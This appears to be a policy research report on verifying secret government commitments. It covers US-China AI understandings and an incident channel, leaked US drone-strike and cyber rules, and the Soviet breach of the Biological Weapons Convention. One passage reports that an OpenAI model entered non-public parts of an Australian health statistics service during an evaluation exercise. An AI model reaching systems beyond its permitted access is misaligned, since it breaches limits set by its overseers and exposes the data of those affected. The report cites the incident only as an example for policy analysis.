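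The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That phrase is in neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview, so it should not count as a readout from either government.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. By early December, neither government appeared to have reported a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or Washington may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. A tracker should list the November exchange as unconfirmed rather than held or missed.

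### Applying the rule clause by clause

The table sorts the main points by who affirmed them. The last column covers only whether the governments agreed, because none of these statements would be evidence that either government has complied.

| Point | Washington | Beijing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Affirmed | Affirmed, according to news reports | Very probably agreed |
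| Government dialogue on AI (May 2026) | Not in the fact sheet | Announced | Chinese claim until September |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | Affirmed | Affirmed | Agreed |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Affirmed | Affirmed | Agreed |
| The name "super intelligence" | Attributed to both leaders | Not in the list | US claim |
| Testing and human authority on the agenda | Expected by Bessent | Not in the list | US claim |
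| Staffing, alert threshold and response | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Announced by Bessent | Xi urged human control of AI in general | US claim, partly supported |
| Separate November session of the dialogue | No report found | No report found | Unknown |

A point can move between categories, as the dialogue did between May and September. The rule is also weak where two governments affirm the same words but mean different things by them. This is the main problem with the nuclear pledge and could also affect the incident channel.

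### How the incident channel would handle a real case

The two governments still have much to settle, as a recent accident shows. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients.

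Suppose the model had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead. The company would first have to tell the US government. Officials would then have to decide whether an intrusion that apparently exposed no personal records was serious enough to report, and they might disagree. If they alerted China, Chinese officials would have to judge whether the warning was honest or a cover for espionage. China might ask for the model's logs or demand that OpenAI shut the model down, and the public statements don't cover whether the US would have to grant either request.

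Christopher LaRoche makes a similar criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Neither side could be sure that the other was using the channel to report every serious incident. If Washington sent three alerts in a year, Chinese investigators might be able to confirm that all three were accurate, but not whether there had been a fourth incident. A year without alerts could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the Americans had set a high threshold, or that they were hiding something. A published threshold would reduce this uncertainty, because China could then treat hiding an incident above it as a breach. At present it is hard to see what failure to report would breach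 the September understanding.

### Whether unverified understandings are worth having

Governments can set up these arrangements quickly, which is a good argument for them. Beijing first announced the dialogue in May, and both sides had endorsed it and the incident channel by September. A treaty with inspections would take much longer to negotiate and might never be ratified. None of the statements includes a verification method, although researchers proposed one for the two countries in November 2026.

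Crisis contact can also be useful without verification. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. An official can judge an alarming message more easily if she has dealt with the sender before. LaRoche cites the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as a precedent. At the September talks, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that such mechanisms could make stability between the countries more durable (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

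The two governments can partly test the channel themselves, unlike the nuclear pledge. Each can send a trial message and see how long the other takes to answer. An answer would show that somebody was on duty, but not that the other side would report a real accident. Outsiders would learn the result only if one of the governments told them.

Modest talks could also become a basis for later rules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even this. Officials might begin by comparing how they classify accidents and eventually agree on a threshold for alerts. The US-Soviet nuclear reductions show that rivals can go further and accept detailed checks, but neither the US nor China has committed to that in its current statements.

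Critics can reply that an understanding without a shared meaning or a test of compliance may be worse than none if it makes people complacent. A legislator who heard that China had agreed to keep humans in charge of military decisions might see less need for defenses against autonomous weapons. Both governments also get favorable headlines immediately, even if no one ever staffs the channel. Political support could easily fade, too. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, and he spoke against global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

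The objection is much stronger against the military understandings than against the channel. If nobody answers a hotline, the government that calls soon finds out and loses little. But either side could fail to keep a promise of human control for years without the other noticing, so neither military should plan as though the other is keeping it. The US and China would be justified in using the channel while continuing to collect intelligence on each other's weapons.

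The two governments could make the channel more credible without exposing secrets if each named the office responsible, published a few examples of incidents that would require an alert, and set a time limit for sending one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments' readouts of that meeting include human involvement in military decisions, in similar words, Bessent's claim will have become an agreement, but if only the American readout does, other states should still treat it as a claim.

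## US rules on drone strikes and cyber operations that were secret and later came out

Lawsuits and a leak have exposed the secret texts of three older sets of US rules, so outsiders can compare what the government announced with what it decided in private. They cannot yet do this for the US and Chinese governments' policies on AI.

- On May 23, 2013, President Barack Obama announced rules for killing or capturing terrorism suspects outside war zones. The public received a three-page fact sheet, the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force in Counterterrorism*. The rules themselves, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), filled 18 pages and stayed secret until August 2016.
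- In 2017 the Trump administration replaced them with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) and published no summary. The Biden administration released the 11-page text, with redactions, in 2021.
- In October 2012 Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. The White House had released a short summary by the following April, and in June 2013 the Guardian published the whole directive.

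| | Strike rules of 2013 | Strike rules of 2017 | Cyber directive of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Lethal force only against a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons", if capture is not feasible, with near certainty that the target is present and no civilian will be hurt | None | Principles and processes for using cyber operations alongside other national security tools |
| Who approves, according to the text | The head of the CIA or Pentagon, if other department heads agree and the president knows; the president, if they disagree or the target is American | The president for a new terrorist group and in some other cases; otherwise senior officials approve a plan, and commanders choose attacks within it | The president, if serious consequences are likely; the defense secretary or an agency head can act first in some emergencies |
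| Exceptions | The president can approve strikes outside the rules, for instance to protect another country's people; a separate addendum covered Pakistan | "Variations" from the standards "where necessary" | The US can act without an affected country's consent in approved military actions, in self-defense or if the president decides to |
| What observers had inferred | The CIA would get an exemption in Pakistan | The imminent-threat test for individuals had gone, but near certainty about civilians remained | Strict standards, with operations outside government networks only for defense |
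| Still redacted after release | One condition for lethal force, the contents of targets' profiles and a general provision | How sure officials must be that the target is present, and some cases that need the president's approval | Nothing, because the leaked copy was complete |

### The Pakistan exemption

Most of the 2013 fact sheet was accurate. When the guidance came out, Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture* found little major information that the government had not already disclosed. The new details were mainly about procedures. Lawyers had to review every plan, the agency that carried out a strike had to report on it within 48 hours, and certain members of Congress received updates on approved targets at least every three months.

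The most important exception was in a separate classified addendum that Obama had attached to the rules, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2015. It freed the CIA in Pakistan from the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat to Americans. Chesney (2015), in *Waiving the "Imminent Threat" Test for CIA Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, pointed out that the Journal's story indicated the CIA still had to be nearly certain that no civilians would be hurt. Zenko, in *Obama's Drone Strikes Reforms Don't Apply to 46 Percent*, estimated that the US had conducted 96 drone strikes since the announcement, 44 of them in Pakistan, and concluded that the rules had not applied to 46% of strikes. That conclusion goes too far, both because of the remaining requirement on civilian harm and because some of the targets may have met the imminent-threat test anyway.

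Secretary of State John Kerry had said in Pakistan in August 2013 that the rules covered all US drone strikes. Zenko could not tell whether Kerry was misleading people or did not know about the exemption. But a member of a congressional oversight committee told Zenko that officials had made the exemption clear to them.

Outsiders had good reason to suspect an exemption. Four months before Obama's announcement, The Japan Times' *CIA drone war exempt from counterterror playbook* (2013), a Washington Post story, reported that US officials planned to let the CIA continue its strikes in Pakistan for a year or more before complying. The day after the announcement, Woods (2013) concluded from the White House's papers that the CIA would probably keep control of those strikes until at least 2014. The law professor Ryan Goodman and a co-author later guessed that the CIA had a temporary exemption, because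 the fact sheet covered standards that were already in place or that "will be transitioned into place over time". Goodman recalled this in Just Security's *CIA Exemption from President's Restrictions on Drone Strikes in Pakistan*.

Nobody outside the government could tell how wide the exemption was. Chesney had thought the government might be treating parts of Pakistan as an extension of the Afghan war, in which case none of the guidance's limits would have applied there. Goodman said it was news that the guidance applied to the CIA in Pakistan at all, so secrecy had hidden a safeguard as well as the exemption.

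Even the meaning of the waiver is uncertain. Chesney understood that officials read "imminent" loosely, to mean something close to "continuing". He suspected that the words "U.S. persons" mattered more, because without them the CIA could attack people who threatened only Afghans or other allies.

The unredacted parts of the guidance released in 2016 do not mention Pakistan. An analyst who compared them with the fact sheet line by line would have found the fact sheet mostly accurate but missed the exemption for Pakistan.

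Officials could also change where the rules applied without changing the text. The 2013 guidance covered only places outside "areas of active hostilities", a phrase it did not define. In 2017 the Trump administration declared three parts of Yemen to be such areas, which allowed a dramatic increase in airstrikes there, according to Just Security's *Targeting Yemen and the Repeal of Obama Constraints*.

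### A civilian safeguard that survived on paper

In October 2017 the New York Times reported that Trump had approved looser strike rules. Human Rights Watch (2017) noted that the administration had neither denied nor acknowledged them. *Presidential Policy Guidance* (Siemion, 2017) cites press reports that the new policy would no longer require an imminent threat to Americans but would still require near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Times sued for the text that December. Nearly three years later, a federal court ordered the government to lift the total secrecy around the rules (ACLU, 2020).

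The press reports described the text of the 2017 rules accurately. The rules applied the threat test to the terrorist group instead of the individual, and a group already fighting the United States did not have to meet it. They also required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but officials then used the "variations" clause to loosen that requirement. *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*, a Times report reprinted by Gulf News, says the Biden administration reviewed the rules for particular countries and found that many kept near certainty for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" that adult civilian men would not be harmed. Charlie Savage, a Times reporter, wrote that the review had found the policy "stricter on paper than in practice".

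A foreign government with a perfect copy of the 2017 rules would therefore have overestimated how well they protected civilians. It would also have needed the plan for Yemen, for example, to learn the standard that applied there.

Even Biden's officials, who had access to the files, struggled to judge the results. They disagreed about whether the military's estimates of civilian casualties were accurate, which helped slow a review that was meant to take 60 days. Thomas Bossert, who had helped develop the Trump rules, reasonably argued that nobody should replace them without examining the results, but the government lacked reliable data for doing so.

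### The offensive half of the cyber directive

The summary of PPD-20 left out the directive's most controversial part. EPIC's *White House Releases Unclassified Summary of Presidential Cybersecurity Directive* (2013) quotes the White House as saying the directive would integrate cyber tools with "the full array of national security tools". The Next Web's *Meet Presidential Policy Directive 20, the United States' new cyberwar policy* (2012) relayed the first press report, which had emphasized strict standards for confronting threats.

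The Guardian's *Obama Orders U.S. To Draw Up Overseas Target List For Cyber-Attacks* reported that the directive also ordered officials to draw up a list of potential foreign targets. The defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director had six months to report on the scope of a plan that would identify systems the United States should be able to attack and suggest when it might do so. EPIC (2013) criticized the White House for leaving the proposed attacks out of the summary. EPIC attributed them to the NSA, although the directive gave the planning to those three officials.

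The text also included restraints. McClatchy's *Obama Orders List of Foreign Cyber Targets* (2013) reported that the president had to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, property damage or retaliation. The government also had to seek consent from countries where it expected an operation to have effects, though the exceptions were broad.

Under one clause, until officials agreed on a communications strategy, they were to say publicly that all US government activities in cyberspace were "consistent with the principles" of a strategy published in 2011. Hearing that line from ten officials would have provided no more evidence than hearing it from one, because all ten would have been following the same instruction.

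### Errors of fact and omissions

Few of the official statements about these rules were false. Kerry's assurance was wrong about the imminent-threat test, though apparently right about the protection of civilians. The fact sheet also stated flatly that the United States would not use lethal force against a terrorist who did not pose an imminent threat to Americans. That was untrue in Pakistan, but the White House could have pointed to its caveat about standards still to come, or to a clause reserving the president's authority in "extraordinary circumstances".

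The other problems were omissions, and not all of them made the rules look better than they were. The fact sheet listed five criteria for a lethal strike, but the guidance had a sixth, which is still redacted. Just Security's analyst inferred from a nearby footnote about "operational disagreements" that it concerned agreement between agencies. If so, the fact sheet left out a restraint. The omission from the PPD-20 summary was more serious, because a reader who believed the whole summary could still have thought the directive was about defense.

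Another government can use evidence to challenge a false statement, and the official who made it may lose credibility. An omission is harder to challenge because the other government may not know there is anything to ask about.

Redactions show where text is missing, as New Zealand's labeled cuts do, and their length can help readers guess the missing words. When the government released Biden's strike rules, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum*, The New York Times used the length of one blacked-out passage to infer that it contained the words "reasonable certainty". The passage set out how sure an operator must be that the target is the person Biden had approved for killing. The newspaper had also learned that the senior US diplomat in a country must approve strikes there, a rule not visible in the released text.

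### What a partial public record can show

Until a secret policy comes out, outsiders have to rely on the partial information about it in the public record.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Who must produce a policy and when it is late | Whether officials finished it in secret |
| Budgets | Whether the government is paying for tests, staff or training | How strict the rules are |
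| Contracts | What a supplier must build, or what uses it forbids | Rules for systems the government builds itself |
| Required notices to legislators | That a policy changed, and roughly when | What the new policy allows |
| Testimony and official statements | What an official will defend in public | Exceptions the official does not know about or cannot mention |
| Audits and internal reviews | Whether practice matches the rules | Anything the reviewers could not see |
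| Lawsuits | That a text exists and, eventually, much of its wording | Separate papers outside the release |
| Leaks | Exact wording, including exceptions | Whether the text is complete or still in force |
| Observed conduct | What the state did and how often | Which rule, if any, allowed it |

US law requires the president to notify Congress of changes to the rules for using military force. The White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) stated that Biden had approved "rigorous standards and procedures" for strikes. This is enough evidence that Biden adopted a policy, but "rigorous" is only the government's description of it.

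Lawsuits produced much more, but slowly. According to the ACLU, the strike rules issued by Obama, Trump and Biden all came out only after the ACLU, the Times or both sued. Savage, who has pursued many such cases for the Times, writes that a request for government records "rarely works" without a lawsuit. In February 2016, the judge in the Obama case questioned whether the government could withhold the whole text. Courthouse News reported that the government's lawyers agreed within weeks to prepare a redacted version. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) noted that the public still did not learn what kind of intelligence US officials needed before deciding to kill someone.

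These sources are most useful together. Counts of drone strikes showed that the CIA was still active in Pakistan, but not whether its targets met the imminent-threat test. The Post's story gave a possible explanation, and the fact sheet's caveat made it more plausible. All three were public for nearly two years before the Journal reported the addendum.

### Weighing the evidence in numbers

Observers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their minds about a claim, based on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

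Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a hidden policy keeps a safeguard the government has promised in public. The government then misses the date for publishing the policy. She estimates that the chance of a delay is 50% if the policy keeps the safeguard and 70% if it does not, since officials may be slower to publish bad news. Out of 100 such policies, 60 would keep the safeguard, and 30 of those would be late. Of the other 40, 28 would be late. So 30 of the 58 late policies, or about 52%, would keep the safeguard. Her estimate should therefore fall by only about eight percentage points.

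A favorable report from a credible auditor with full access would be much stronger evidence. If the probability of such a report is 0.8 when the safeguard is there and 0.1 when it is not, her belief should rise from 60% to about 92%. The table adds two weaker kinds of evidence, each applied to the same starting belief of 60%.

| Evidence | Probability if the safeguard is kept | Probability if it is not | Belief afterward |
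|---|---|---|---|
| Missed publication date | 0.5 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Scripted public assurance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60% |
| Favorable audit of the main text only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Favorable audit with full access | 0.8 | 0.1 | 92% |

All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for hidden policies. An analyst who put the probability of a missed date at 0.9 for a policy without the safeguard would get 45% instead of 52%. The exact results matter less than the contrast between weak and strong evidence.

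The scripted assurance is not evidence, because officials would give it whether or not it was true, as with the line in PPD-20. The third row reflects a problem with the 2017 strike rules, which had exceptions in the plans for particular countries. An auditor who read only the main text would have correctly reported that it required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but would have missed those exceptions. Other governments should therefore ask which documents an auditor has read.

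An analyst can also count the same evidence twice. Three independent missed deadlines, each with the probabilities in the first row, would reduce her belief from 60% to about 35%. But if one understaffed office was responsible for all three documents, the second and third delays would add little evidence.

She also has to define the safeguard precisely. If the Journal was right, "the CIA must avoid civilian deaths in Pakistan" was true in 2014 and "the CIA follows all the published conditions in Pakistan" was false, though the two claims might have seemed nearly the same at the time.

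### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that silence can reveal bad news. They were writing about sellers who can prove the quality of their products, but the reasoning also applies to governments.

In a simple example, ten governments have secret AI policies, one at each quality score from 1 to 10. Each can prove its score without any downside, and outsiders assume that a silent government has the average score of all the silent ones. That average starts at 5.5, so governments with scores of 6 or more publish. The average of the rest falls to 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. The government with a 3 publishes next, then the one with a 2. Only the government with the worst policy stays silent, and outsiders can tell that its score is 1.

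The argument is weaker if publishing harms the government that publishes. Suppose enemies can exploit the published text, and the harm to each government is equivalent to losing three points. Governments with scores of 8, 9 and 10 still publish. A government with a 7 would be left with 4, which is the average score of the seven silent governments, so it gains nothing by publishing. Other states can then infer only that a silent government has a score from 1 to 7.

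The inference that silence hides bad news also weakens if secrecy is routine. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Presidential Policy Directives* includes 43 directives from the Obama years, 13 of them with no title or text. An observer who treated every gap as a sign of bad news would have to believe that Obama was hiding something shameful in nearly a third of his directives. A government may also be silent because it has not finished the policy, or because outsiders could not check what it disclosed.

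In two of the strike cases, the US government withheld facts about its rules that would have reflected well on it. The Obama administration did not explain that its rule on civilian casualties still applied to the CIA in Pakistan, although Goodman thought doing so would have helped its reputation. The Trump administration's 2017 text kept the requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but the administration would not admit that the text existed. Anyone who inferred from this silence that Trump had dropped the requirement would have been wrong about the text, though closer to the truth about how officials applied it in some countries.

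Obama published a fact sheet on his strike rules, while Trump published nothing about his, which turned out to be looser. This is only one case, but it suggests that observers should pay more attention when a government stops publishing something than when it withholds a document it has never published. The Pentagon has also departed from its own practice by staying silent about the revised Directive 3000.09. But the strike rules of 2013 and 2017 each took more than three years to come out, so observers can infer little from a delay of a few months.

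Outsiders can learn more from a government's silence if they ask for something it could disclose with little harm. A government may have good reasons to withhold its targeting rules, but it could often say whether any secret document waives a published safeguard, without naming the agency or country concerned. A refusal is a warning sign if the government usually answers such questions, but not if it refuses every time, whatever the answer.

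## The Biological Weapons Convention as a ban without inspections

The Soviet Union's biological weapons program completely contradicted its public policy, whereas the secret US strike rules only partly departed from the public version. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons, then secretly expanded its program into the largest ever known. A deadly accident in 1979 made other governments suspicious within a year, but they needed more than a decade to confirm their suspicions.

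### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else get them.

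The treaty bans items according to their purpose and has no list of forbidden germs or equipment. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on its meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the "general purpose criterion" prohibits everything relevant to the convention unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This has kept the ban up to date, because it covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But the same flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

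Suppose a visitor finds an army laboratory growing anthrax in a large tank, and the director says it is for testing a vaccine. The visitor can ask how many animals the tests involve and how many spores each one needs. If the tests need a few grams a year and the tank produces kilograms, vaccine testing does not explain the quantity. If the amounts match, she learns less, because bacteria multiply and a laboratory that keeps a small legal stock can grow a large illegal one after she leaves. Counting battleships was much easier because they could not be multiplied this way.

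The convention also has no inspectors. The ban on chemical weapons has an international organization to implement it, but the biological convention has only a support unit in Geneva with four posts, which organizes meetings and collects paperwork. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other party or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any investigation of itself. No state asked the Council to investigate until 2022, when Russia requested an investigation of US-supported laboratories in Ukraine and only China voted with it.

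### The Soviet program and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons program when it signed the convention. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian agency that grew to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people in research institutes, pilot plants and factories that could also make ordinary products. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. In 1975 a Soviet delegate told a disarmament conference that his country had no biological weapons.

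In April 1979 anthrax from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), began killing people in the city. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock and people occasionally catch it from infected animals. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to the same paper. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, while later counts put the deaths at 68 or more.

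The first outside evidence came from newspapers. According to the National Security Archive, early press reports estimated that thousands had died, and reports in early 1980 described an explosion at a secret military installation. US intelligence analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979 and found possible support for the story. The reports had greatly exaggerated the death toll but were right that spores had escaped from a military site.

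American agencies disagreed about what this proved. In a secret paper from around March 1980, published as the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, an interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare program at the site. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but seeing too little evidence that the facility was currently producing them. Some independent scientists doubted even the accident. For much of the 1980s, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, considered the meat explanation plausible.

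Insiders revealed the wider program. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a program ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Moscow still would not admit that the program existed. Hoffman (2010), who published internal Soviet documents, describes how the leadership debated the cover-up while rebuffing American and British protests. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, the program's second-ranking scientist, defected to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

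Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. The head of his committee on the chemical and biological weapons treaties still expressed doubt that the laboratory was the source.

Meselson went to the city to investigate. His team interviewed victims' relatives and collected documents that Soviet officials had failed to confiscate. Two local pathologists had preserved organs from the autopsies and examined them again. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone was parallel to a north wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern.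 The researchers also identified the day of the release, and Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*.

| Date | New evidence | What it supported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Press reports, satellite images, intercepts | An accident at a military site | Whether the site was making weapons |
| 1989 | Pasechnik's defection | A very large secret program | Whether others could confirm one man's account |
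| 1992 | Yeltsin's admission, Alibekov's defection | Military responsibility and the scale of the program | Whether all the work had stopped |
| 1994 | Maps of victims, wind records, livestock deaths | The source and date of the release | What the spores were for |

Outsiders therefore waited 13 years for an admission and 15 for scientific proof of the source. The study could not establish the purpose of the spores, and purpose decides whether a state has broken the convention. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* estimates that the release may have been as small as several milligrams, an amount that a laboratory doing purely defensive research could also have lost. The evidence about purpose came mostly from the defectors and the Russian government.

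### Why a published policy would not have helped

Suppose the Soviet government had published its complete rules for civilian laboratories in 1979, and foreign experts had found them excellent. Even if the rules had been genuine and the civilian laboratories had followed them, the experts would have learned nothing from them about Biopreparat's secret work, which was done under different orders.

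The same could happen with other technologies that have both peaceful and hostile uses. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into another country's. Even if most of the government's agencies obeyed a published policy that restricted the model to defense, a secret unit could use a copy for attacks, and other states could not detect this by reading the policy.

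But the Soviet case does not show that most such promises are false. Guthrie argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and that the convention played a major part in this. It is hard to know how much the convention contributed, because many governments may have had little interest in these weapons anyway.

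Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and still operated for 15 years before Pasechnik defected. Without the accident and the defections, outsiders might have known much less about it, and a program with 50 employees would have been far easier to hide. So the case does not show that cheating eventually comes to light. Governments that rely on insiders to expose cheating therefore have an interest in protecting whistleblowers, including those from other countries.

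### Visits that stopped at the military gates

The United States, Britain and Russia tried to settle their suspicions directly. In a joint statement in September 1992, Russia said it had ended its offensive program, and the three governments agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with nonmilitary sites and then moving to military ones.

American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones. The sites included a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. The Russians were suspicious of it, although it had been a drug factory for decades. The three governments never agreed on rules for visits to military sites, and the process stalled in the mid-1990s. No American or British team got into Compound 19 or the other Russian military laboratories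 under the agreement.

The visits therefore left out the most important sites. They also showed that visitors could remain suspicious after seeing a legitimate factory, because a building that once made weapons can look as though it might make them again.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

Negotiators in Geneva began work in 1995 on a protocol that would have let every party check the others' compliance. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories and certain other facilities. A new international organization would have made random visits to declared sites and could have investigated alleged breaches at any site, declared or not.

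The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, mainly because it thought the protocol would not catch cheating states. Most visits would be to declared sites, and a state with a weapons program could hide it elsewhere or clean up before the visitors arrived. Supporters replied that the protocol was never supposed to provide certainty. A cheating state would have had to either declare a suspicious site, which would invite questions, or hide it. If a defector then exposed the hidden site, the failure to declare it would be a breach, so accusers would not need to prove what the site was for.

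Supporters could also point to Iraq, where UN inspectors had found strong evidence of a biological weapons program without seeing a weapon. Iraq had imported about 39 tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for about 17 tons. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. However, the UN Security Council had forced Iraq to accept the inspectors' powers after a war, and no government would have accepted comparable powers in the protocol.

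The United States also argued that visitors could steal trade secrets from drug companies or learn about weaknesses in American biodefenses. Supporters answered that the host could cover equipment and limit what visitors saw, as chemical companies already did during inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. This reply was stronger for companies than for biodefense, because a company could hide a recipe and still show that it was making a vaccine. A military laboratory might have to hide the experiments that visitors most needed to understand.

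Six weeks later, The New York Times reported on secret American biodefense projects. In one, officials had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts to see how easily terrorists could do it. In another, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said both were defensive, and they may well have been, but a foreign inspector who came across them could reasonably have suspected a breach. The projects made the American fear of misunderstandings more convincing but also gave other states a good reason to want visits.

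The United States then proposed ending the negotiations. Several delegations wanted to carry on, and CBW Events (2025) notes that they could have if the parties had not needed consensus. No one has revived the draft.

### What the annual returns contain

The parties do have one regular exchange of information. Since 1987 they have sent one another annual returns, which they call confidence-building measures. States agreed to these at a review conference in 1986 and last revised the forms in 2011. Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by April 15. There are six forms:

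- Form A covers research centers, laboratories and national biodefense programs.
- Form B covers outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins.
- Form C covers the publication of research results.
- Form E covers laws and regulations.
- Form F covers past offensive and defensive programs.
- Form G covers vaccine factories.

More states now file returns. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the parties. Another 108 had arrived by September 12, 2025, the latest count available. The head of the support unit said in a briefing that the number of states that had never filed a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

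Each state decides who can read its return. At the time of the briefing, 35% of the 102 returns filed that year were open to the public and the rest were restricted to other parties. Researchers and journalists could therefore read about 36 returns, from fewer than one in five parties.

A missing return is weak evidence of bad faith. Officials told the support unit that they often lacked the staff or the legal authority to get information from other ministries. In a poll at a workshop in late 2024, a third of the officials who responded said they spent more than two weeks preparing a return.

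### What a restricted return can and cannot prove

Suppose a state reports one biodefense laboratory with 60 staff and lets only other parties to the convention read its return. The public learns only that the state has filed. A foreign government can compare the return with earlier ones, scientific papers and its own intelligence. If its satellites show a second building with the same unusual ventilation at an army base, it can ask why the return leaves that building out. The building may be innocent, such as a new military hospital, but without the return the foreign government would have found it harder to know what to ask.

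A restricted return can be useful to a government with good intelligence but almost useless to a researcher. It also puts any false statement on record, which could embarrass the state later. Restricting a return may encourage a cautious government to include more detail, though outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

But the return is still the state's own account. It can be correct but incomplete, and it cannot prove what scientists intend to do with the germs at the sites it lists. The Soviet Union filed returns from the first year of the system without disclosing its offensive program, and the United States left the Nevada germ factory out of its returns. The two omissions differed greatly in seriousness, but other states could not have found either by reading the forms.

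The head of the support unit told delegates that the returns are not a substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues also point out in *BWC confidence-building measures* that there is no formal capacity to compile or summarize the returns. Each government has to do this for itself, and most apparently do not. Of about 60 officials polled at the 2024 workshop, 29% never looked at other states' returns, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7%, about four people, did so regularly. About 77% thought it would be useful to discuss the returns together. The poll was small and may not be representative, but it suggests that governments are getting less out of the returns than they could.

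Making the forms more demanding could help, but it might also discourage states from filing them. Guthrie notes that filling in the forms is useful even if no other state reads them, because a government has to find out what its own ministries and laboratories are doing, and officials who rarely talk to one another have to share information. Confidential reports to an inspectorate, as in the nuclear safeguards system, can do more because inspectors are assigned to check them.

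### The working group in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, which put verification back on their agenda after 21 years. They urged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not. At their annual meeting that December, the parties could not agree on a program of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The meeting was scheduled for three days but ended after one. None of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position in the procedural dispute, according to CBW Events (2025), but under the consensus rule a single state can block a decision.

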